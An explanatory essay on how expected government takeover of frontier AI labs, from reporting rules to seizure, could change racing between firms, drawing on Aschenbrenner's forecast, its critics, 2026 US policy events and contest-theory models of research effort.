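# Expected Government Takeover of AGI Projects and Its Effect on Racing Between Firms

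## What counts as a government takeover of an AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of private companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. Many of the people who run, fund or study those companies expect a government to take control before one of them succeeds, or soon after. That expectation may change how the companies behave now. A firm that thinks the state will take what it builds has less reason to hurry, but it may also have reason to hurry more, to hide its progress, or to become the company officials prefer to work with. The effect depends heavily on what "taking control" means, because owners who must report test results are in a very different position from owners whose company is seized.

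### The companies and the prize

Definitions of AGI vary slightly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, defines "artificial superintelligence" in nearly the same terms, although most writers reserve that term for AI far beyond human ability. The bill covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a ban on superintelligence as the bill defines it would also forbid AGI.

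A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building frontier models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These firms are racing when they spend more, move faster or take less care than they would if no rival could reach AGI first. For example, a lab is racing if it tests a model for six weeks because a competitor is close, when it would have taken six months if it were alone.

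The prize firms race for is everything their owners and leaders expect to gain, in money and influence, from reaching AGI first. The first to arrive might gain far more than the second, because its AI could do the research that produces still better AI, turning a small lead into a large one. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes weaker versions of this loop already at work: the best model attracts users whose activity supplies training data, revenue buys computing power, and a better coding model helps engineers build its successor sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes the reasoning further, setting out an argument that the first AGI project could grow into a world government. These claims about AGI itself remain conjecture. jhallard also notes that, up to early 2026, the top places on performance rankings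 changed hands every few weeks, which suggests that no firm had a runaway lead.

### Ownership and control

A takeover here means any act that gives a state decisive control over a lab's most capable models, whether or not the state owns the company. In hard nationalization, the state becomes the owner of the company or its key assets. In soft nationalization, the company stays private, but the state gains control through rules, contracts, orders or a partial stake. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* instead uses "soft" only for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which leaves out the orders and access rules that have mattered most so far.

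A government can take control of an AGI project without acquiring any shares in the firm. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, June 2026) argues that the useful questions are who has custody of a model, who decides on its release, who may use it and who has final authority. By that test, a reporting rule is not a takeover, though it may lead to one. A power to block releases is a borderline case. A firm has lost control if the state can redirect or withhold its models at will.

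The levers of soft nationalization fall into four groups, and each runs from light to heavy:

- Management: official monitoring, then resident inspectors, then seats on the board and a say in who runs the company.
- Operations: limits on training runs, customers, uses and computing power. A rule that a lab must check its customers' identities can grow into official approval of each large contract, and finally into a state agency as sole distributor.
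- Security: background checks for researchers, secrecy orders on their work, rules for protecting the models.
- Finance: special taxes, caps on profit, minority stakes, and "golden shares", which carry a veto over major decisions whatever their size.

Officials can combine these as the occasion demands, so two takeovers with the same name may have little in common.

### Seven forms, and what the owners keep

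The table orders the main forms roughly by how much control they give the government over the company. The entries for what the company keeps are inferred from how each measure works. The last column separates measures that US labs have been subject to from those that have only been threatened or proposed.

| Form | Revenue | Ownership | Power to decide | Standing in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
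| Compelled reporting and testing | Kept | Kept | Kept, but with less secrecy | Reporting duties from 2023 to January 2025; a voluntary testing scheme since |
| Power to delay or block a release | Late, or lost for that model | Kept | Kept over training and internal use | In practice since June 2026 |
| Priority access for the military | Kept | Kept | Lost over military use | A threat in February 2026 |
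| Partial equity stake | Shared with the state | Diluted | Depends on votes and vetoes | Proposals |
| Merger into a state-led project | Whatever the terms allow | Possibly kept | Mostly lost | Proposals |
| Seizure | Lost | Lost, with or without payment | Lost | Proposals |
| Ban on private training at the frontier | Kept on existing models | Kept | Lost over the next model | Proposals |

The government first imposed reporting requirements, through President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, developers had to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests, but did not have to run any particular test. A Senate bill of September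 2025 would go further by requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, also directs the testing program to draw up options for oversight "including potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely. Testing alone places little burden on the owners, but it lets the state learn how close each lab is to superintelligence, which it must know before it can take more severe measures.

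Blocking a release directly reduces a company's revenue. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because the company could not check nationality at scale. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports, OpenAI restricted a new model to customers the administration had approved. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The White House disputes this, and an official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) denied that it approves releases. A July 2026 bill would write part of such a power into law. *Kill switches for most powerful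 AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order that a model causing catastrophic harm be slowed or stopped, and that a company defying an emergency shutdown order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

A government order blocking a model's release prevents the lab from selling it. But unless the order also covers internal use, the lab's researchers can still use the model to build the next one, so the race between firms continues.

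Priority access makes the state a customer the firm cannot refuse. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the threat that drew attention to this form of access. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he would use the Act to obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In a thought experiment based on that dispute, jhallard describes how access could escalate to direction and then control. The military first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then asks for the newest model, finds that it refuses certain tasks because of how the company trained it, and demands a retrained version. At that point the state is shaping the product as well as buying it, and the owners have lost a decision about training that they would have considered theirs.

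An equity stake is the easiest form of takeover to quantify. If the state takes a fraction *s* of a company without paying, the existing owners keep 1 − *s* of whatever the company later earns. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a stake of 5 percent, which would leave owners with 95 percent of those earnings. Senator Sanders's proposal of 50 percent, described in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, would leave them with half. Such stakes are no longer unusual in American policy; the Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired equity since 2025. The percentage is a poor guide to control, however, because a government with a small stake and a golden share can block a merger or a release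 that it could not block with a large non-voting stake.

Most people who hear of a "Manhattan Project for AI" picture the labs merging into a state-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a merger and called it the Project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the government could get a state-led project by nationalizing the labs, building its own independent project or forming a partnership with the labs. An independent project would leave the labs intact and give them a new rival with a state's resources. A partnership might leave shareholders with a contractor's income and little control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the fullest version, in which all Western development merges into a single project, ending the race among Western labs. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*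 describes an opposite design, which would keep AGI inside private corporations, open their shares to investors around the world and deliberately lower the risk of expropriation.

After a seizure, the owners hold only a claim to compensation, and advocates of public ownership disagree about how much they should get, and when. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would give them "$20 and bus fare". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support nationalization if investors reject the labs, at which point there would be much less value to take. The state may also gain less than the owners lose, because researchers can resign. In a scenario imagined by one insider, jhallard, the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

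A ban on private training could come about in two ways. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the DPA, read literally, might let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the act goes that far. The companies would remain private and keep their existing products. The bill from Sanders and Casar is broader because it would forbid any person or entity in the country, including the government, to develop superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and the "corporate death penalty".

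The ban also shows a weakness in ranking these measures from mild to severe. A firm deciding how hard to race should care about how much of the future prize remains, and ranking the measures that way would change part of the table's order. The ban removes the entire prize, even though it takes no shares and doesn't affect current sales. A 50 percent stake looks more intrusive on a company's books but leaves half the prize to compete for.

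### How a state moves from one form to the next

The Cairo Review expects Washington to escalate in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over certain training runs, releases and users. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified development streams, depend on defense contracts and direct capacity to government priorities. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds these stages inadequate, or after a crisis. Problems with compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutionality make a direct takeover slow. A regime like the defense industry, in which companies stay private but serve government priorities, avoids most of these problems.

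Four triggers could push the United States into the third stage or past it:

1. A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in cyberattack, biology or autonomous research.
2. The government loses visibility, because it learns of a major training run or a jump in capability too late.
3. The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands assured access and the right to override the company.
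4. A geopolitical shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The scheme is one analyst's forecast, and the stages may not come in order. The summer of 2026 fits it reasonably well. The orders and requests about releases belong to the second stage, though the testing framework that should govern the first was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) also expects equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on state contracts and export controls to come well before any seizure in most democracies. If these forecasts are right, a lab will lose control gradually, one decision after another, and can revise its expectations each time.

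### China: steering before seizure

The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, so it has less need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach state steering. Beijing can allocate computing power, steer purchases, pair private labs with state-owned enterprises, require firms to register their models, and issue informal instructions through party channels. A lab under such pressure can serve national goals while its founders keep their shares and most of their commercial income.

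Outright seizure would also put at risk the elite engineers, fast product cycles and open research networks that make the labs useful. A nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The article lists conditions under which Beijing might go further, including a lab that becomes indispensable and resists guidance, a crisis over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough. Even then, it predicts tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal expropriation. Expected intervention is more likely to change behavior in the United States, because American founders have to guess whether the state will come to have final authority, while Chinese founders have presumably assumed from the start that it does.

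### Five things a firm must guess

No firm knows which of these forms it will face. What it does today depends on its guesses about five things.

1. How likely is a takeover? The answer differs by form, and a lab may think a block on its next release probable and seizure remote.
2. When will it come? A state that steps in before AGI exists takes away a hope; one that waits until afterwards takes a working system, and perhaps only after the owners have profited from it.
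3. What will set it off? A lab can do little about a calendar date or a foreign crisis, but if the trigger is a level of capability, the leader brings the takeover on by its own progress.
4. Which firms will it hit? If the state takes only the leader, second place becomes more attractive. If it picks one lab to run a national project, firms may compete for that position instead.
5. What will the owners be paid? The compensation rate, meaning the share of the prize's value that owners receive if the state takes it, could in principle lie anywhere from almost nothing to the full amount, and at the full amount a purely financial owner would hardly mind being taken over.

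## Who expects a takeover, and on what grounds?

Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a takeover in June 2024, in a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the United States would have some form of state AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He presented this as what will happen whether or not anyone likes it, and added that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in other technologies.

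He argues that superintelligence will determine which states are militarily strong, and that startups can neither guard it from foreign spies nor handle its dangers. He expects officials to realize this in time to act. He then expects the leading labs to merge, more or less willingly, into a national effort, though a reader could accept the early steps of the argument and still doubt this one.

### Does superintelligence decide military power?

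Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He cites superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a nuclear deterrent before anyone used it. He thinks a lead of a few months might decide a war. He considers AGI closer to nuclear weapons than to the internet, although it will also have civilian uses, as nuclear technology did.

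States do not take over every industry their armies need. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which every tank and missile depends on, yet private firms developed it and mostly still supply it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing, where the government is a customer and often not the largest one. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give one country a sudden lead over all its rivals, which electricity never did. His premise therefore depends on how fast the advantage grows, which nobody has observed.

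The nuclear comparison has a different weakness. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a bomb does its damage when a state launches it, while a released model does damage later, when many separate users misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. If most of the danger comes from release, a government can deal with much of it without merging the labs by controlling releases, as Washington began to do in June 2026.

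### Can private labs guard it and control it?

Security is the main argument for the Project. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner judges that a private company probably cannot withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work in sealed government rooms and physical guards at the data centers. He thinks the need for this security is nearly enough on its own to require a government project, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could trigger one.

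*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed a year of inquiry into how such a project might work, goes further and says all the frontier labs have almost certainly been penetrated already. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim. Even if it is true, the labs could be secured without merging them. The research group Forethought argues that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, and that the companies would comply because so much money would be at stake. A single project might also attract heavier and earlier attacks.

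Aschenbrenner also does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to hold something like the nuclear button. He trusts courts, elections and military law more than the special governance structures that labs have devised. Gibbons shares the worry about executives but points out that the US president can order a nuclear launch alone, that members of Congress have tried to limit that power, and that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with it. Without further rules, handing AGI to the state would move control from one person to another.

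On safety, he fears competition will push every lab to rush through the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A careful country would use up some of its lead to solve safety problems, but rival labs could do that only by coordinating. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the facts change every week. He is not sure a government project would be competent, only that the startups would be worse.

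### Will the state notice in time?

Aschenbrenner argues from precedent. In late February 2020, American officials were still playing down Covid. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The American government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and a committee followed, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began in December.

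The state did eventually act in both cases, so a fair test would also include threats that never produced an emergency response. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the essays, mentions the many diseases that governments have left to ordinary health policy. The bomb precedent also suggests that the government could act too late, since more than two years passed between the letter and the crash program, and the intelligence explosion might be over in one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem and calls the timing an important open question, though perhaps less important than whether the project will be competent. He writes that if the government gets involved only at the end, spies will already have the secrets.

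### Will the labs merge?

Aschenbrenner says that the labs will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. He models this on the safety promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were voluntary in the same qualified sense. He imagines a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud-computing companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

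Aschenbrenner expects "a more suave orchestration" than nationalization, though he allows that it might come to that. Many summaries of his forecast call it nationalization anyway. He compares the likely result to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also notes that the Project would be unusually private by the standards of nuclear weapons, because companies that make parts for nuclear bombs are never allowed to possess a finished one.

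The comparison with defense contractors supports his conclusion less than he suggests. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate companies that bid against each other. If the Pentagon can get what it needs from rival contractors, it could presumably get it from rival labs too, so the step from close cooperation to a single project needs a separate argument. He argues for that step on the grounds that the West must pool its chips and scientists to stay ahead of China.

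### What Aschenbrenner says about firms before the takeover

*Situational Awareness* forecasts a government AGI project but says very little about how companies would behave if they believed the forecast. It argues that the project is necessary by making general points about competition: labs are startups "with all the usual commercial incentives", competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion, and at least some will neglect safety. It never discusses whether a company that expected a takeover would slow down, speed up, conceal results or try to become the government's favorite, and it does not say what shareholders would be paid.

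Aschenbrenner expects that after the most dangerous period, the companies in the national consortium, and others, will sell civilian applications privately, just as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He does not draw these inferences himself, but if owners believed this, they would expect the takeover to delay and shrink their prize but not eliminate it, and membership of the consortium might itself be worth competing for.

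He also reports that the idea of the Project surprised most of his friends in San Francisco in 2024, though they found it obvious once they had thought about it. If they were typical, the labs were not yet acting on any expectation of a takeover. By contrast, *America's Superintelligence Project* reports, in an account that is also anecdotal, that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years.

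### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and the Project to be underway between late 2026 and 2028. Early criticism focused on the technology. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind forecasts of AGI by 2027. By 2026, the official US government page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declared that the country was in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intended to win it.

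The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI spread quickly through the US government. Gibbons recounts that a congressional commission on China recommended such a program in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The closest thing to an actual program is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories. It is meant to use AI for science, and it leaves the frontier labs unchanged.

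In the fall of 2026 the administration chose a looser arrangement. On September 29 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day he met executives including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes the safety agreement he announced as voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

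A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now coordinates policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It has told labs to report incidents and has 120 days to do its work (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so its recommendations should arrive in early 2027.

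Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, described the plan in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The president has ordered that nothing hold up innovation. The task force may divide AI regulation among several agencies, and officials want to rely on outside audits and reports to company boards. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews of new models, which have covered the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The plan does not involve merging the labs.

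Aschenbrenner's forecast has so far been right about the government's growing attention to AI, but not about the form its involvement would take. An intelligence chief runs AI policy, and the government has shown that it will order restrictions on who can be a model's customer. But the labs remain rivals, and officials describe their own role as light. This is weak evidence against a Project by 2028, because Aschenbrenner also predicted that the government would act late and suddenly. That prediction also makes his forecast almost impossible to refute before its deadline.

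### Control without a merger

Cheng and Katzke (2024) answered Aschenbrenner within three months in *Soft Nationalization*. They agree that national security will draw the government in, but call formal consolidation of the labs "legally, politically, and practically unlikely". The industry already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike nuclear physics in 1942. Google, Microsoft and Meta have built their long-term plans around AI, so detaching a lab from its parent would damage the whole company and provoke a huge legal fight. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for their country's lead, and would hesitate to end that competition.

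Cheng and Katzke argue mainly that officials can get what they want through measures less drastic than full nationalization. The government already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and in 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, including their boards and executives. Cheng and Katzke expect similar measures to accumulate at the labs as worries grow, with full nationalization as a last resort. They also predict that Washington will not slow AI development on its own while China continues. Events since 2024 fit their account better than Aschenbrenner's, though theirs is so broad that almost any new rule would count as evidence for it.

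Forethought reaches a similar view by examining why people think a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two firms could both profit even if they split the revenue equally. One lab might gain a dominant lead, but the government could require it to sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or to sell older weights to rivals. A state with strong security interests can still act through contracts and partnerships.

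The government could also take control without any published measure. Two officials might visit each leading lab and say that their superiors would like to follow its progress unofficially, to avoid a fight in Congress. The company would agree because its lawyers know that the laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to be used against it. The officials would then learn how close AGI is, and the government could turn informal monitoring into formal control when it chose. Those who find this plausible argue that security staff will see the importance of AGI before elected politicians do, because their job is to think about the balance of power. This approach would fail if AI improved too quickly for the officials to act.

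Informal control would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of a public merger is weak evidence against it. It would also confuse the labs, since none could be sure what arrangement its rivals had reached.

### What AI executives expect

The Cairo Review observes that until early 2026, discussion of state control stayed mostly within AI safety circles, classified policy work and speculative scenarios. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made it public. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, said in June that he had spent six months telling industry leaders "we're going to be nationalized". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying he had long thought that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but Futurism reports that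 in March he did not consider nationalization very likely on the current trajectory.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Karp bases his warning on a political backlash he expects against companies that promise to eliminate office jobs while refusing to help the military. Fortune's figures behind the anger include more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 by early June and a fall of roughly 20 percent from the 2024 peak in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25. The warning is convenient for Karp's company, which sells to the Pentagon, and he gives no probability or date.

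The reason for a takeover probably affects its form. A government worried about spies and weapons wants control over models and the people who build them, and may not care who collects the profits, so a lab's owners could lose their power to make decisions. A government answering voters who have lost their jobs wants money, which a large equity stake would provide, and the owners could lose half their earnings.

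### Advocates, opponents and the labs' own warnings

Supporters of nationalization often start from what the labs say about themselves. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman is not sure whether the predictions of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors, but he distrusts the companies in either case.

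Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to jobs, arguing that executives who predict mass unemployment can hardly call it unfair if the public takes a share of their companies. Schneier and Sanders rely less on danger. They point out that OpenAI and then Anthropic began as attempts to protect AI from corporate motives, but both ended up guarding investors' interests.

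David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, charges that the labs invite nationalization by issuing such warnings. He opposes both nationalization and government stakes, as Ma reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). The essays by Ackerman and Jacobin partly support his charge, because both use the labs' predictions as evidence. But silence would protect a lab only if officials had no other way to learn what its models could do, and the Commerce Department now reviews those models. If executives believe Sacks anyway, they have a reason to speak less openly about danger. That would be an unwelcome effect of expecting a takeover, but for now it is conjecture.

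Adam Thierer made the fullest case against state control in June 2026, for the R Street Institute. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches survive, and would protect those choices from newcomers. He cites the federal board that once set airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help reform the board, but Kahn found the airlines' influence over it so strong that he helped abolish it. Thierer thinks partial ownership has similar effects, and points to the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also fears that a government with influence over AI models would use it to control speech.

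Thierer predicts that AI firms under state control would "race to curry favor" with officials. On his account, labs would still compete, but they would shift effort from research to politics. His prediction is about firms already under state control, but a firm that only expected it would have reason to start courting officials early.

### Does the forecast help to bring the Project about?

*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes the claim that the forecast is only a description. The critique relies on securitization theory from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. That then justifies measures that normal politics would rule out. For example, a missile that kills five people across a border might bring a military response, while a power plant whose smoke kills ten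 a year would not.

The critique draws on a study by Nathan Sears of ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that great powers tended to fail when they treated a danger as a matter of national survival, and did better when they treated it as a danger to everyone. "Situational Awareness" mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, by the critique's count. Once governments believe that survival depends on reaching AGI first, they will race even if no serious competitor exists, and a pause will be politically very difficult.

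The word count shows how Aschenbrenner frames the issue, but it is not evidence that he influenced any government. *America's Superintelligence Project* provides some evidence that he spread the idea, crediting his essays with bringing talk of a Manhattan Project from Silicon Valley to the mainstream. The congressional commission made its recommendation within months of the essays, but its members might well have reached the same view without him, since officials were already limiting China's access to advanced chips in 2022.

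### One project or several?

If the labs did merge, the race between them might end, or governments might continue it. In a December 2024 research note that it describes as rough, Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western firms, but doubts that it would do so by much. Teams inside a project can compete with each other, and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. Some of the competition that a merger removes is also useful, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

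The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down later without falling behind. But China might centralize in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

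Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival would have the skill to expose abuses or a reason to sell the public equally good systems, and the project would be close to a single president. The note suggests a compromise in which one body trains the base models and tests them for safety, then lets several private companies adapt and sell them. Firms would still compete for customers but would no longer race to train the largest model.

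Some readers thought the note had missed important points. One objection is that each project has some chance of building a disastrous AI system, so having more projects makes it more likely that someone will. Another is that centralization would slow AI progress enormously. If so, pooling chips would not lengthen the American lead and could shorten it, though everyone would have more time to work on safety. Nobody has data on how much centralization would slow progress, which depends largely on how well a government would manage the project.

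*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, models a race between two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, while a country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If that gain exceeds c, both countries accelerate, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country whose rival accelerates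 loses c either way.

For example, if the winner-loser gap A − B is worth 100 and x is 0.3, a side that accelerates alone gains 20, and restraint is possible only if the shared cost is above 20. Merging the American labs would not change this calculation unless it changed the gap, the odds or the cost. The model also assumes that governments already set the pace for their companies, so it describes the world after at least a soft takeover and cannot show how firms behave while they wait for one.

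Some later discussion concerns a project shared between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for one and sets out a preferred design. Such a project could end the race among its member states, but other states would still have a reason to compete.

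## How does an expected takeover change what a firm gains by winning?

Suppose the first firm to reach AGI earns a prize worth W. With probability q the government seizes the prize and pays the owners a share c of its value, the compensation rate. Otherwise the owners keep everything. On average, winning is then worth

W(1 − q + qc)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.2 this comes to 0.6W, so the prospect of a takeover alone lowers the expected value of the prize to the owners by 40 percent. With full compensation (c = 1), the value would be W however likely the seizure, which is why the law on compensation matters so much.

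A simple reason to expect labs to slow down is that a takeover would shrink their winnings. A firm keeps buying chips and hiring researchers until another dollar of spending adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If those winnings shrink by 40 percent, the firm reaches that point at a lower level of spending.

But the formula covers only the winner. A firm deciding how hard to race compares winning with losing, and a takeover may also change the value of losing. A lab that came second in a private race could still sell good models to millions of customers. If the government closed every lab except the one it chose, coming second might be worth almost nothing, and firms could have more reason to race than if they expected no takeover.

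### Why effort follows the winner-loser gap

Economists often analyze races with a model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. In its simplest version, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends 30 while its rivals together spend 70 wins with probability 0.3. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the model to elections, lawsuits, lobbying and competitions for contracts. The model also suits research, because under certain conditions a patent race gives firms the same incentives as a Tullock contest.

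Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, add a prize for the loser. Let the winner receive W and the loser L, and let two equal firms spend x and y. The firm that spends x expects a profit of

L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x

A firm receives W if it wins and L if it loses, so it competes only for the gap, W − L. If it spends x and its rival spends y, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it stops spending when (W − L) × y/(x + y)² = 1. Equal firms spend the same amount, so y = x and each spends a quarter of the gap, (W − L)/4. If W and L both rose by 50, neither firm's spending would change.

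With n equal firms, each spends (n − 1)/n² times the gap. That is 25 percent of the gap with two firms, about 22 percent with three and 16 percent with five. Each firm spends less as more firms compete, but total spending rises from 50 percent of the gap with two firms to 80 percent with five.

The gap matters with or without the lottery. *Optimal grading contests* (2022) studies contestants of differing ability who compete for a series of ranked prizes. A bigger first prize always raises expected effort, and a bigger last prize always lowers it. Increasing the prizes in between can raise or lower effort, depending on how ability is distributed. With more than two labs, then, a better deal for the runner-up could either calm the race or intensify it.

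### One race under four expectations

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equal firms race for AGI. Without a takeover, the winner's position is worth 100 and the loser's 20. When the firms expect a takeover, they put its probability at 0.5.

| What the firms expect the state to do | Value of winning | Value of losing | Gap | Effort per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
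| Seize the winner, pay its owners 40 and leave the loser alone | 70 | 20 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Keep the winner as a state contractor worth 60 and shut the loser down | 80 | 10 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Pay the winner's owners 100 and shut the loser down | 100 | 10 | 90 | 22.5 |

Each value is an average over the two possibilities. For instance, a winner that would become a contractor has an even chance of getting 100 or 60, which averages to 80.

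In the table, expecting a seizure of the winner alone cuts effort by more than a third, while expecting full payment for the winner and closure for the loser raises it by an eighth. An expected takeover speeds up the race if it would take more from the loser than from the winner. When the state pays the winner in full, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses 20, so both firms race harder. When the winner becomes a contractor, it loses 40 and the loser loses 20, so both reduce their effort. The probability q affects only the size of the change, so if firms disagree about whether a takeover would slow them down, learning that it is more likely than they thought will not resolve the disagreement.

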